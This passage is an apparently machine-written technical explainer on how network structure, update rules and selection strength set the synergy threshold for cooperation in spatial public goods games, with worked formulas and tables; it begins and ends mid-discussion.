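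r* = G(N − 1)/(N − G).

The threshold depends on the network only through the population size N and the group size G. The same formula gives the threshold for randomly formed groups in a well-mixed population, so under this rule a regular graph gives cooperators no advantage over random groups. Birth-death updating has the same threshold because on a regular graph it also depends on comparisons between adjacent players, and the remaining factors cancel.

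The threshold reflects an average over different arrangements of cooperators and defectors. On the square lattice with payoffs added up and c = 1, a lone cooperator earns more than its neighbours only if r exceeds 8.33. Along a straight border between a large block of cooperators and a large block of defectors, a cooperator earns 18r/5 − 5 and the defector facing it earns 7r/5, so the cooperator earns more once r exceeds 2.27. Under weak selection, neutral copying determines how often each arrangement occurs, and cooperators' advantages and disadvantages balance at r = 5 in a large population.

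When selection is stronger, payoffs affect which arrangements occur, and the balance point need not be 5. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), at an intermediate selection strength cooperators survive on the lattice from r = 3.74 and eliminate defectors only above 5.49. The result r* = G therefore applies to the weak-selection limit.

### Death-birth

Under death-birth, the competitors are two steps apart, so every difference stretches over two steps:

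(r/G²) × {[τ(2) − τ(0)] + 2k[τ(3) − τ(1)] + k²[τ(4) − τ(2)]} > τ(2) − τ(0).

For the same 100 players the braces contain 98 + 184 + 368 = 650, and the threshold is 25 × 98/650, or 3.77. The general formula is

r* = (N − 2)G² / {N[(G − 2)C + G + 2] − 2G²}.

As N grows, this approaches the limit G²/[(G − 2)C + G + 2].

Li, Wu and Wang (2013), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone*, had reached the version without triangles by pair approximation. Their calculation starts from the one extra cooperating neighbour behind the rule b/c > k. With payoffs added up, each contribution to a game gives every member rc/G. The cooperator's lead then has three parts:

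- its own contributions to k games, leaving out the dead player's game, which benefits both competitors equally;
- the extra cooperating neighbour's contributions to two games;
- one contribution from beyond that neighbour, because a cooperating neighbour in turn has one more cooperating neighbour than a defecting one.

These add up to k + 3 = G + 2 contributions. The cooperator pays c in each of its G games, so it is ahead when rc(G + 2)/G > cG, which simplifies to r > G²/(G + 2).

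For a single cooperator, their result is a fixation probability of about

1/N + δ × [rc(G + 2)/G − cG] × (N − 1)/(2N).

With 100 players, groups of five, c = 1, δ = 0.001 and r = 5, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is 1.10%, compared with 1% under neutral drift. As in the donation game, this chance exceeds 1/N exactly when a lone defector's is below 1/N, and exactly when it exceeds the defector's. Li and colleagues tested the threshold in simulations with 400 players and a million runs per setting, and it matched the results on both random regular graphs and random graphs with uneven degrees.

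Pair approximation leaves out triangles, as Wang and colleagues point out. This causes little error on random regular graphs, where triangles are rare, but it makes the predicted threshold much too high on many lattices.

### Why triangles help only under death-birth

On the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners, each player has four neighbours, as on the square lattice. Two of the six pairs of a player's neighbours are linked, so C = 1/3. Under death-birth, a large kagome lattice has a threshold of 25/8, or 3.13, compared with 3.57 on the square lattice. Under pairwise comparison, both lattices have a threshold of 5.

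Triangles enter the algebra through p(3), which first affects τ(4). A sum reaches four steps only if payoffs come from two steps away and competitors are also two steps apart. Wang and Su say this is why triangles matter only under death-birth updating. It also explains why triangles don't affect the donation game, where players help only their immediate neighbours and the sums stop at τ(3).

We can use the walk sums to calculate how much one unit of payoff from a contribution helps the contributor's strategy to spread, depending on whether the unit goes to the contributor, a neighbour or somebody further away.

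| Who receives one unit of payoff | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth | Death-birth, N = 100, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contributor | N − 1 | N − 2 | 98 |
| A neighbour | −1 | N/k − 2 | 23 |
| Anyone further away | −1 | −2 | −2 |

In a large population, a payoff to a neighbour counts 1/k as much as the same payoff to the contributor under death-birth updating, and counts for nothing under pairwise comparison. As in the donation game, the difference arises because the neighbour's competitors are one step further away under death-birth updating.

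Triangles in the graph increase the number of shares that neighbours get. Two adjacent players always meet in the two games they organise themselves, and each common neighbour adds another. Each neighbour gets 2 of the 25 shares on the square lattice and 3 on the kagome lattice, where the players further away get 8 in total instead of 12. The contributor gets 5 on both. Under death-birth updating, the shares that count are 5 + 8/4 = 7 on the square lattice and 5 + 12/4 = 8 on the kagome lattice, which gives thresholds of 25/7 and 25/8. Under pairwise comparison, only the contributor's own 5 shares count, so the threshold is 25/5 = 5 on both lattices.

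The same table gives the rule b/c > k for the donation game, because a gift of b to one of k neighbours is worth b/k.

The effect is large on lattices with big neighbourhoods. The table gives thresholds for large populations, which follow from the formulas and the return chances that Wang and Szolnoki list for most of these lattices. The fourth column gives the death-birth threshold for the same group size without triangles.

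| Network | G | C | Death-birth, no triangles | Death-birth | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb, 3 neighbours | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Square, 4 neighbours | 5 | 0 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Kagome, 4 neighbours | 5 | 1/3 | 3.57 | 3.13 | 5 |
| Ring, 2 neighbours on each side | 5 | 1/2 | 3.57 | 2.94 | 5 |
| Triangular, 6 neighbours | 7 | 2/5 | 5.44 | 4.45 | 7 |
| Square, 8 neighbours | 9 | 3/7 | 7.36 | 5.79 | 9 |
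| Square, 12 neighbours | 13 | 5/11 | 11.27 | 8.45 | 13 |
| Square, 24 neighbours | 25 | 12/23 | 23.15 | 16.03 | 25 |

Without triangles, the threshold r* is lower under death-birth than under pairwise comparison by 2G/(G + 2), which is always less than 2. For groups of 25, that lowers the threshold by only 7%. With triangles, r* under death-birth approaches G/(1 + C) for large groups, so the reduction stays proportional to group size. Clustering cannot lower r* below G/2, because C cannot exceed 1.

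Wang and Su find the same pattern on small-world networks, which they make by randomly rewiring some links of the ring in the table. Rewiring destroys triangles, and r* rises as they disappear, but the rise is large only under death-birth updating.

### Does cooperation win inside the dilemma?

On a regular graph, as in a single group, a player gets back r/G of every unit it contributes, so the dilemma exists only for r between 1 and G.

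Under pairwise comparison and birth-death, selection favours cooperation only when r exceeds G(N − 1)/(N − G). This threshold is always above G, the value of r beyond which contributing raises a player's own payoff. When r is between G and the threshold, selection works against cooperation even though contributing would benefit the contributor. With 100 players and groups of five, this happens for r between 5 and 5.21.

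Under death-birth updating, selection can favour cooperation even when contributing lowers a player's own payoff. At r = 4 on a large square lattice, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.8, a net loss of 0.2, yet selection still favours contributors. This happens for r between 3.57 and 5 on the square lattice and between 3.13 and 5 on the kagome lattice.

The death-birth threshold falls below G only if the population is large enough. In a network without triangles, N must be greater than G(G − 1), which is 20 for groups of five. With exactly 20 players the threshold is 5, and with eight players, the fewest possible in a triangle-free network where everyone has four neighbours, it is 25. Triangles lower the required size. On a lattice with eight neighbours per player and C = 3/7, the threshold falls below 9 once there are at least 29 players, compared with 73 without triangles.

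| Square lattice, G = 5 | N = 25 | N = 100 | N = 400 | Very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 4.60 | 3.77 | 3.62 | 3.57 |
| Imitation | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| Pairwise comparison and birth-death | 6.00 | 5.21 | 5.05 | 5 |

### When a player's own success counts

The imitation rule lies between pairwise comparison and death-birth because, as in the donation game, it mixes their two kinds of contest. Wang and Szolnoki show that under weak selection the condition is

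π(0) > [2/(k + 2)] × π(1) + [k/(k + 2)] × π(2).

The same walk sums then give, for a large population,

r* = G²(G + 1) / [G² + 3G − 2 + (G − 1)(G − 2)C].

Under imitation, r* is 75/19, or about 3.95, for groups of five on a graph without triangles. A neighbour's payoff counts 1/(k + 2) as much as the contributor's own, which also explains the k + 2 rule in the donation game. Triangles still help cooperation, but less than under death-birth updating. On the kagome lattice the imitation threshold is 3.57, the same as for death-birth updating on the square lattice.

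*Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* arrives at the same value from a more general rule. In its formula, a player sees s of its neighbours and gives some weight to its own strategy. If the player gives itself the same weight as each neighbour it sees, the formula gives these thresholds for a large square lattice:

| Neighbours the player sees | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
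| r* | 5 | 4.31 | 4.07 | 3.95 |

The threshold is the same as under pairwise comparison when a player sees one neighbour, and the same as under imitation when it sees all four. Seeing a second neighbour changes the threshold most, because at least two neighbours must be visible for them to compete with each other for the player's place. If the player gives no weight to its own strategy, the threshold is 3.57 whenever it sees two or more neighbours.

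Pairwise comparison prevents cooperation in the social dilemma because every comparison includes the player's own payoff. If players ignore their own payoffs, comparing only two neighbours is enough to give cooperation the full advantage it has under death-birth updating.

### Players who tend to keep their strategy

People often stay with what they are doing even when something else works better. Wang and Szolnoki add this inertia to the imitation rule by multiplying a player's own fitness by a factor m when the player considers changing strategy. With m = 1 the rule is ordinary imitation, and with a large m the player almost never changes. Inertia differs from selection strength because it makes players reluctant to change whether or not their strategy is doing well.

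For a large population, their result amounts to

r* = G²(k + 2m) / {k[(G − 2)C + G + 2] + 2Gm}.

On the square lattice this is (50 + 25m)/(14 + 5m), which rises steadily with m.

| Factor on the player's own fitness (m) | 0 | 0.14 | 1 | 7.4 | 55 | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r* on a large square lattice | 3.57 | 3.64 | 3.95 | 4.61 | 4.93 | 5 |

At m = 0 the player ignores its own fitness, so the rule is death-birth. As m grows, the threshold approaches that of birth-death, but the process does not become birth-death, and strategies rarely change. Three thresholds that researchers had derived separately are therefore points on one curve. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold does not depend on the inertia m.

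Wang and Szolnoki tested this with simulations that started from equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, so cooperation succeeded if the average final share of cooperators was above one half. They used square lattices of 25, 400 and 10,000 players, with four or eight neighbours each. The share crossed one half where the formula predicted. The evidence is strongest for the small lattices, because they ran two million simulations per setting with 25 players and 10,000 with 400 players, but only one with 10,000 players. In separate simulations with 25 and 400 players, they confirmed that inertia doesn't move the threshold under pairwise comparison.

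They attribute the harm to inertia slowing the formation of clusters. Snapshots of the 10,000-player lattice after 100 rounds show large blocks of cooperators when m is 0.14 but only small, scattered islands when m is 55. Defectors do well when there are many borders to exploit.

This explanation doesn't fit the weak-selection result. In the limit, inertia reduces every player's chance of changing by the same factor, so the population passes through the same patterns more slowly. The snapshots compare the two lattices after equal time, when one has had more changes. Inertia also slows clustering under pairwise comparison, but the threshold there stays at G(N − 1)/(N − G).

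The formula suggests a different cause. A larger m gives more weight to contests between a player and its direct neighbours, where a contributor gains no advantage from raising its neighbours' payoffs, and less weight to contests between two neighbours for the player's place. When payoffs are strong enough to shape the clusters, how fast clusters form may also matter, and the effect can reverse. In earlier simulations with strong selection, cited by Wang and Szolnoki, a suitable amount of inertia promoted cooperation on various networks.

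## Changing the fitness function and taking the limit of weak selection

The thresholds for regular graphs depend on the group size, the population size and the clustering coefficient. They do not depend on the selection strength δ or the fitness function, which is linear in Ohtsuki and colleagues' work and exponential in Wang and Su's, because they describe the limit in which δ goes to zero. Outside that limit, the fitness function affects the result, and a larger δ can turn selection against a strategy that it favoured before.

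### The same update under different functions

The defector in the opening example has a payoff of 1, two cooperating neighbours with payoff 2 and two defecting neighbours with payoff 0. The table gives its chance of becoming a cooperator when it updates.

| Function | Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 − δ + δπ | Death-birth | 0.500 | 0.505 | undefined |
| Linear, 1 + δπ | Death-birth | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.955 |
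| Exponential, exp(δπ) | Death-birth | 0.500 | 0.505 | 1.000 |
| S-shaped, 1/(1 + exp(−δ × payoff difference)) | Pairwise comparison | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.500 |

At δ = 0.01, payoffs raise a defector's chance of switching to cooperation under death-birth updating by half a percentage point with either fitness function. At δ = 10, the exponential function makes the switch practically certain, but with 1 + δπ the player still copies a defector about 1 time in 22. Under pairwise comparison, the chance of switching cannot exceed one half, because half the time the player compares payoffs with another defector.

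The first function fails at δ = 10 because it gives each cooperator a weight of 11 and each defector a weight of −9. Researchers who use it keep δ between 0 and 1, but fitness can still be negative in that range. A lone cooperator on the square lattice with r = 3 loses 2 in total, so its fitness is 1 − 3δ, which is negative when δ exceeds one third. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, avoid the problem by keeping δ between 0.0001 and 0.05. *Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion* instead raises every payoff by the cost of cooperating, under strong selection.

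### Why the threshold is the same for all of them

When δ is small, exp(δπ) is approximately 1 + δπ. The function 1 − δ + δπ equals (1 − δ) × (1 + δπ/(1 − δ)), and the factor 1 − δ cancels because every competitor has it. What remains is 1 + δπ with a very slightly larger δ. Under death-birth, a neighbour with payoff π therefore fills the vacancy with probability

(1/k) × [1 + δ(π − average payoff of the k neighbours)],

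plus terms of order δ². In the example each cooperator is 1 above the average, so the two together have a probability of 2 × 0.25 × 1.01 = 0.505.

Any other smooth function with a positive slope at π = 0 gives the same expression, with δ multiplied by that slope. The S-shaped function becomes 1/2 + (δ/4) × (payoff difference).

To first order, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is then 1/N plus δ times a quantity that depends on r, the network and the copying rule. Making the fitness function steeper only multiplies this quantity by a positive number, so r*, the value of r at which the quantity is zero, does not depend on the steepness. The copying rule still affects r* because it determines which players' payoffs are compared.

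Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) worked out how far this agreement extends in well-mixed populations playing two-player games in *Universality of weak selection*. They expanded the fixation probability in powers of δ for a general fitness function and a general pairwise comparison function. The first-order term always had the same form. For pairwise comparison, the second-order terms also agreed after rescaling δ, and differences began only at the third order.

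Suppose players are reluctant to switch, so that they copy an equally successful player with probability 0.12 instead of 0.5. With an S-shaped function shifted in this way, the rescaling means that the fixation probability responds to payoffs as if δ were 1.76 times larger. This is because reluctance makes all copying less likely, but reduces copying of less successful players by a larger proportion.

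The agreement holds only if the function has a positive slope at zero. Wu and colleagues give the counterexample 1/(1 + exp(−x³)), where x is δ times the payoff difference. This function is almost flat near zero, as it would be for players who barely notice small differences, so both the first-order and second-order effects vanish. The agreement also fails when players copy only those who earn more. The direction of every change is then certain however small δ is, so there is no weak-selection limit to take.

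### Where linear and exponential fitness part

The simplest case is a vacancy with two competitors, whose payoffs are π₁ and π₂. The first one wins with probability:

- 1/2 + δ(π₁ − π₂)/4 − δ²(π₁² − π₂²)/8 under linear fitness, 1 + δπ;
- 1/2 + δ(π₁ − π₂)/4 under exponential fitness.

Both expressions leave out terms of order δ³. Under exponential fitness, only the difference between the payoffs matters, at every order in δ, whereas under linear fitness the second-order term also depends on how large the payoffs are. If both competitors receive an extra amount K, their exponential weights both grow by the factor exp(δK), which cancels, but the ratio of their linear weights moves closer to 1.

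With payoffs of 2 and 0 and δ = 0.5, the better player wins with probability 0.73 under exponential fitness and 0.67 under linear fitness. If both players earn 10 more, the probability stays at 0.73 under exponential fitness but falls to 0.54 under linear fitness. Raising payoffs to keep linear fitness positive therefore weakens selection, which can affect the result outside the limit of weak selection.

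Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in the fixation probability. For birth-death updating with a general fitness function, the second-order term depends on the function's curvature and on the payoffs themselves. This dependence disappears when the function is exponential.

McAvoy, Rao and Hauert take this property as a reason to choose the exponential. In *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (2021), they start from five assumptions:

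- fitness is never negative;
- it never falls as payoff rises;
- it changes continuously with payoff;
- δ multiplies payoffs before the conversion to fitness;
- adding the same amount to every competitor's payoff leaves their chances unchanged.

The last assumption means that F(u + K)/F(v + K) = F(u)/F(v) for any payoffs u and v. Setting v = 0 gives F(u + K) = F(u)F(K)/F(0), so adding payoffs multiplies fitness. The only continuous functions that do this are exponentials, and only the scale of δ remains to be chosen. The paper acknowledges that the last assumption need not hold in every population. For example, a player below some minimum payoff might not reproduce at all, and giving everyone the same extra payoff would then matter.

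### How small δ has to be

The first-order formula requires selection to have only a small effect over a whole takeover, which lasts longer in a larger population. The relevant quantity is therefore δN. In the 2006 simulations, δ was 0.01 and N was 100 or 500, so δN was 1 or 5.

The standard example is a type that always reproduces 1 + s times as fast as the rest of a well-mixed population. Its exact fixation probability under birth-death updating is

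[1 − 1/(1 + s)] / [1 − 1/(1 + s)^N].

Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, compare what happens when selection becomes weak first and the population large second, and when the order is reversed. The first order gives 1/N + s/2. The second gives s for an advantageous type and zero for any other. With s = 0.01:

| N | sN | Exact probability | Weak selection first | Large population first |
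|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.45% | 10.50% | 1.00% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.57% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| 500 | 5 | 1.00% | 0.70% | 1.00% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99% | 0.51% | 1.00% |

The first formula is still good at sN = 1, but the second is much better at sN = 5. For a disadvantageous type with s = −0.01 among 500 individuals, the first formula gives a negative probability, −0.3%, while the true value is 0.007%.

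In this example, selection favours the type exactly when s is positive, whichever limit we take first. In games, the order can matter. Suppose two players who hunt a stag together earn 5 each, a player who hunts stag alone earns nothing, and a player who hunts hare always earns 1. Stag hunters earn more than hare hunters once more than a fifth of the population hunts stag. If selection becomes weak first, a lone stag hunter has a fixation probability of 1/N + δ/3 in a large population, so selection favours it. If the population becomes large first, selection does not favour it, because stag hunters earn less than hare hunters while they are rare, and chance can no longer raise their share past one fifth.

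When the weak-selection limit is taken first, the general condition is the "one-third rule": selection favours a newcomer in a game like this one if its strategy does better than the other when newcomers make up one third of the population. Sample and Allen find no counterpart to this rule for the other order, where the newcomer must do at least as well as the other type from the start. In both orders, the newcomer's fixation probability exceeds that of a lone player of the other type if its strategy does better on average when the two types are equally common.

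The linear public goods game mostly avoids this difficulty, because on a large regular graph selection favours the same strategy whatever the share of cooperators. Both orders should therefore give the same r*, though they give different fixation probabilities.

Sample and Allen place the 2006 results in the limit where selection becomes weak before the population becomes large. The simulations with 500 players, at δN = 5, lie outside that limit by the usual standard, yet the fixation probability of cooperators crossed 1/N close to where the theory predicts. This is probably because cooperators' average lead is near zero at the crossing, so selection there is much weaker than it would normally be at δN = 5. Fu and colleagues also found thresholds that matched the exact formula for finite populations well, using random regular graphs of 100 players at δN = 1.

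### What can change when selection is stronger

On a ring, the threshold for a long row of cooperators does not depend on δ. With groups of three, death-birth updating and c = 1, the cooperator competing for a site at the end of the row has an average payoff 5r/9 − 1 higher than the defector competing with it, whether a cooperator or a defector vacated the site. Above r = 9/5 the cooperator has the higher payoff in both cases, so any increasing fitness function favours it at any δ.

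Other graphs have no such single payoff difference. Their thresholds depend on the balance between different arrangements of cooperators and defectors, and stronger selection changes how much each arrangement counts. On the square lattice with pairwise comparison, summed payoffs, r = 5 and c = 1, a lone cooperator earns 2 less than its neighbours, while a cooperator on a straight border earns 6 more than the defector facing it. The chance of copying the better player minus the chance of copying the worse one is tanh(δ × payoff difference/2). At δ = 0.01, this value is three times as large for the border pair as for the lone cooperator and a neighbour. At δ = 1, it is only 1.3 times as large, because copying the better player is already close to certain in both cases.

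Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, asked whether the ranking of strategies under weak selection holds at higher δ. They studied well-mixed populations in which players rarely try a new strategy, and ranked strategies by how common they are in the long run. Under pairwise comparison, the ranking never changes in games with two strategies and two players. With three or more players, whether it changes depends on the imitation function. The standard S-shaped function keeps the ranking in every two-strategy game, but another S-shaped function that looks almost the same reverses it in a three-player example.

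The standard function is special because the odds of gaining rather than losing a cooperator are exp(δ × payoff lead). Multiplying these odds over all possible numbers of cooperators therefore adds the payoff leads in the exponent, and no other function's odds combine this simply. The sign of that sum determines which strategy is more common, and it does not depend on δ.

With three strategies, the ranking can change with the strength of selection even under the standard fitness function. Wu and colleagues drew the payoffs of two-player games at random and found that the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of the games with three strategies. Changes became much more frequent with more strategies. One of their examples is a public goods game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection,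 but defectors overtake them at moderate δ, under both linear and exponential fitness.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, simulated two-player games on networks under pairwise comparison at δ = 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. They used lattices with eight neighbours per player and scale-free networks with eight on average. They found that the networks had less and less effect on the outcome as δ fell, and concluded that the weak and strong limits "are not comparable". Their choice of pairwise comparison probably contributed to the size of the decline, because it is the rule under which regular graphs help cooperation least when selection is weak.

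### Intermediate selection can help cooperation

Stronger selection does not simply amplify or reverse the weak-selection result. McAvoy and colleagues calculated exact fixation probabilities for a cycle and for a star, which has one hub and many leaves. They compared three kinds of help:

- a cooperator pays c for each neighbour and gives each one b, as in the donation game;
- a cooperator pays c once and splits b equally among its neighbours;
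- a cooperator pays c once and gives the whole of b to one random neighbour.

On a cycle of ten players with death-birth updating, b = 4 and c = 1, weak selection favours all three kinds. For the first two, a cooperator's fixation probability is higher than a defector's at every selection strength δ, but for the third, a defector's is higher when selection is strong enough.

The difference comes from chance in the payoffs. Suppose two adjacent defectors are next to a row of cooperators, and the nearest cooperator dies. Its two neighbours, a defector and a cooperator, compete for the empty site. If cooperators split b between their neighbours, the defector has earned 2 and the cooperator 3, so the defector wins with probability 0.4975 at δ = 0.01 and about 0.00005 at δ = 10. If each cooperator instead gives all of b to one random neighbour, then half the time the defector received the dead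 cooperator's gift and has 4, while the cooperator has at most 3. The defector then wins about half the time under very strong selection. Replacing a random payoff by its average is harmless under weak selection but can reverse the conclusion under strong selection.

Under birth-death updating, weak selection works against cooperators on the star, as it does on regular graphs. More surprisingly, for the second and third kinds of help, McAvoy and colleagues found a range of intermediate δ at which cooperators take over more often than under neutral drift and more often than defectors do. They call this range a "sweet spot" between drift and selection. At higher δ, the cooperators' chance of taking over falls below the neutral value again.

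The first steps show the reason. The table gives the chance that a particular player is the next to reproduce on a star with nine leaves, when cooperators split b = 5 and pay c = 1.

| δ | A lone cooperator at a leaf | A lone cooperator at the hub | A cooperating hub with one cooperating leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 8.6% | 8.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.23% | 2.3% | 79% |
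| 2 | 0.0006% | 0.49% | 99% |

A cooperating hub bears its cost once and receives the full 5 from every cooperating leaf, so it does very well as soon as it has one such leaf. Cooperators struggle to reach that point because a lone cooperator loses 1, and one at a leaf also gives 5 to the defecting hub. Strong selection almost always stops them at this stage, and weak selection gives the hub too little advantage afterwards. In the donation game, the hub bears a separate cost for each leaf and gives each one the full benefit, and McAvoy and colleagues found no δ at which cooperators were more likely to take over than they would be without selection.

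For any fixed δ above zero, a cooperator's fixation probability on the star goes to zero as the benefit b grows without limit, because defectors receive the benefit first.

With 2,000 players, a cooperator's fixation probability peaks at nearly 140 times its neutral value. This calculation places the first cooperator where new players most often appear, which is nearly always the hub. The leaves replace the hub so often that the neutral value is only about one in two million, so even at the peak a cooperator takes over only about once in 14,000 attempts. Selection can therefore favour cooperation despite global competition to reproduce, but this result gives no reason to expect cooperation to be common on such networks.

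### Why the theory stays near δ = 0

McAvoy and colleagues could calculate these cases exactly because cycles and stars are simple. On a cycle they only needed to track the number of cooperators, and on a star the number of cooperating leaves and whether the hub cooperates. A star of 2,000 players has 4,000 such states, whereas a general network of 100 players has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, arrangements of cooperators and defectors.

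This difficulty probably has no general shortcut. Sample and Allen report that Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak proved in 2015 that finding the fixation probability on an arbitrary graph is PSPACE-hard when selection is not weak. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists do not expect a fast method for PSPACE-hard problems. The proof does not rule out easier special cases, and Sample and Allen think that simple conditions may exist for some classes of graph.

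Weak selection avoids the difficulty because the thresholds for the donation game and the linear public goods game require only the coalescence times of pairs of players. A network of 100 players has 10,000 ordered pairs, and the work grows as a power of N instead of exponentially, though it is still considerable. Wang and colleagues report in their 2026 review that a personal laptop runs out of memory at about 1,000 players and that the largest population in the literature has about 5,000, while a laptop easily simulates a lattice of 160,000.

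### Is weak selection a reasonable assumption?

The main argument for weak selection, given by Ohtsuki and colleagues, is that a game is one influence among many. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) applies this argument to biology, where reproductive success depends on many factors. McAvoy and colleagues extend it to culture, where a person has many behaviours that others might copy and a single new one may attract little notice.

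This argument supports a small δ, but the exact formulas require a small δN, so in a population of 10,000, δ must be well below 0.0001. If δ is 0.01 in that population, selection is weak in each act of copying but still determines the outcome in the long run. The thresholds for the linear game should still hold in that case, but the formulas for the fixation probability do not.

The argument also depends on how fitness is calculated from payoff. Suppose two people earn 2 and 0 from a game, and each also earns 100 from everything else. At δ = 1, linear fitness gives the first a 50.5% chance of being copied rather than the second, so the other income makes selection weak. Exponential fitness gives 88%, because the shared income cancels. Under exponential fitness, other influences are not enough to make selection weak, and the players must also respond only slightly to differences in payoff.

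Selection is sometimes strong. McAvoy and colleagues cite the peppered moth in England, whose dark form spread when soot covered the trees where it hid from predators. For people, the evidence is mixed. According to *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014), experiments suggest that people may adjust their strategies only weakly in response to payoffs, though it had been unclear how far their choices differ from random ones. But McAvoy and colleagues cite work in which models with intermediate selection reproduced people's behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects it.

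## From weak to strong selection on lattices and random regular graphs

Under pairwise comparison and weak selection, a large regular graph does not help cooperators, and the critical synergy factor equals the group size G. Stronger selection changes this. Wang and colleagues ran a two-player game on a lattice with death-birth updating, in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.7 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. They found drift at selection strength δ = 0.01 and a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors at δ = 0.1. Physicists have mapped a similar change by simulation in the public goods game under pairwise comparison.

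The noise K sets the strength of selection, from almost random copying when K is very large to K = 0, where a player copies a neighbour only if that neighbour earns more. Below, c = 1 and players add up their payoffs from all the games they join, unless stated otherwise.

### One threshold becomes two

On a square lattice with groups of five, either defectors take over, cooperators take over, or the two coexist. Physicists call these outcomes phases, and a phase diagram shows which one occurs at each K and r. In *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, Javarone and Battiston (2016) drew one for 10,000 players, half of whom started as cooperators and half as defectors. They varied r from 3.4 to 6 and averaged 100 runs per setting, each lasting up to a million updates per player.

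| Noise K | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Defectors only below r = 3.75, cooperators only above 5.5, a mixture in between |
| About 10 | No mixture: defectors win below r = 5 and cooperators above it |
| 50 | The same, but either strategy can win when r is close to 5 |
| 10,000 | Either strategy can win, and r makes little difference |

As K falls below about 10, the single threshold at r = 5 splits into two, and cooperators and defectors coexist between them. The value of r at which the two strategies are equally common also falls below 5, so by that measure stronger selection helps cooperators on the lattice.

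A rough calculation explains the uncertainty near r = 5 at high noise. When copying is nearly random, a cooperator's average lead over a neighbouring defector is the net return on its own five contributions, or r − 5. Starting from equal numbers, cooperators win with a probability of about

1/(1 + exp(−N(r − 5)/(2K))).

With 10,000 players and K = 50, this is 73% at r = 5.01 and more than 99.99% at r = 5.1. A larger K widens the range of r in which chance can decide the outcome.

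At K = 10, δN is 1,000, far too large for the exact weak-selection formulas, yet the threshold is still 5.

### How clusters protect cooperators

At K = 0 only the ranking of payoffs matters, and one can find it by counting contributions. On the square lattice, a cooperator gets 5 shares of its own contributions. Any player gets 2 from each cooperator next to it or diagonally across, and 1 from each cooperator two steps away in a straight line. Each share is worth r/5, and a cooperator pays 5 in total. A cooperator therefore earns more than a defector next to it when

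r > 25/(cooperator's shares − defector's shares).

The table applies this to several arrangements. Its last column covers a simpler version of the game, in which each player earns only from the game it organises.

| Cooperator compared with a defector next to it | Shares, cooperator and defector | r needed, all five games | r needed, own game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone cooperator | 5 and 2 | 8.33 | Impossible |
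| A member of a 2 × 2 block | 11 and 5 | 4.17 | 2.5 |
| The corner of a 3 × 3 block | 13 and 5 | 3.13 | 2.5 |
| A straight border between large blocks | 18 and 7 | 2.27 | 1.67 |

A lone cooperator cannot spread at any r for which the game is a social dilemma, but a large enough block of cooperators can, because its members benefit from one another's contributions and only a few defectors have access to them.

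Defectors also do well when they are few. A lone defector among cooperators receives 20 shares and contributes nothing, while each neighbouring cooperator receives 23 and contributes 5. The defector earns more whenever r is below 8.33. At r = 4, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators spreads among defectors, and a single defector spreads among cooperators. The mixture lasts because neither strategy can easily eliminate the other.

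Noise makes mistakes along these borders more common. Hauert says that clustering favours cooperators and noise favours defectors. As this would predict, cooperators do best at K = 0 in the full public goods game, but in games between pairs of players, whether they do depends on the network.

### Why groups and pairs respond differently to noise

Szolnoki and colleagues compared groups of different sizes on four networks. With G = 2, each link has its own two-player pool. With larger G, each player and all its neighbours form a group. Bigger groups produce bigger total payoffs, so the researchers divided both r and K by G to make the cases comparable. The table shows the noise level at which cooperators survive at the lowest r.

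| Network | Pairs (G = 2) | Full groups |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, 4 neighbours | Intermediate K | K close to 0 (G = 5) |
| Honeycomb lattice, 3 neighbours | Intermediate K | K close to 0 (G = 4) |
| Random regular graph, 4 neighbours | Intermediate K | K close to 0 (G = 5) |
| Triangular lattice, 6 neighbours | K close to 0 | K close to 0 (G = 7) |

On the square lattice with pairs, cooperators and defectors stop coexisting at both extremes of noise, and cooperators replace defectors at r = 2, the group size. With groups of five, the r that cooperators need to survive falls steadily as the noise K approaches zero. Larger groups let cooperators survive at a lower r/G at every noise level, but slightly raise the r/G at which cooperators eliminate defectors.

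Earlier work on two-player games had linked cooperators' survival at low noise to triangles in the network. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* and its companion paper *Cooperation in noisy case*, both by Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, use a game in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. A larger b makes it harder for cooperators to survive. They survive at the largest b when the noise K is about 0.32 on the square lattice and about 0.37 on a random regular graph with four neighbours. As K goes to zero, they cannot survive on either network at any b above 1, but on the kagome lattice, which contains triangles, they survive up to b = 1.5.

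Vukov and colleagues explain how triangles help cooperation. Suppose three cooperators form a triangle among defectors, on a network where neighbouring triangles share one player. Each cooperator earns 2, and each defector next to one of them earns b.

1. One of those defectors copies its cooperating neighbour, which now earns 3.
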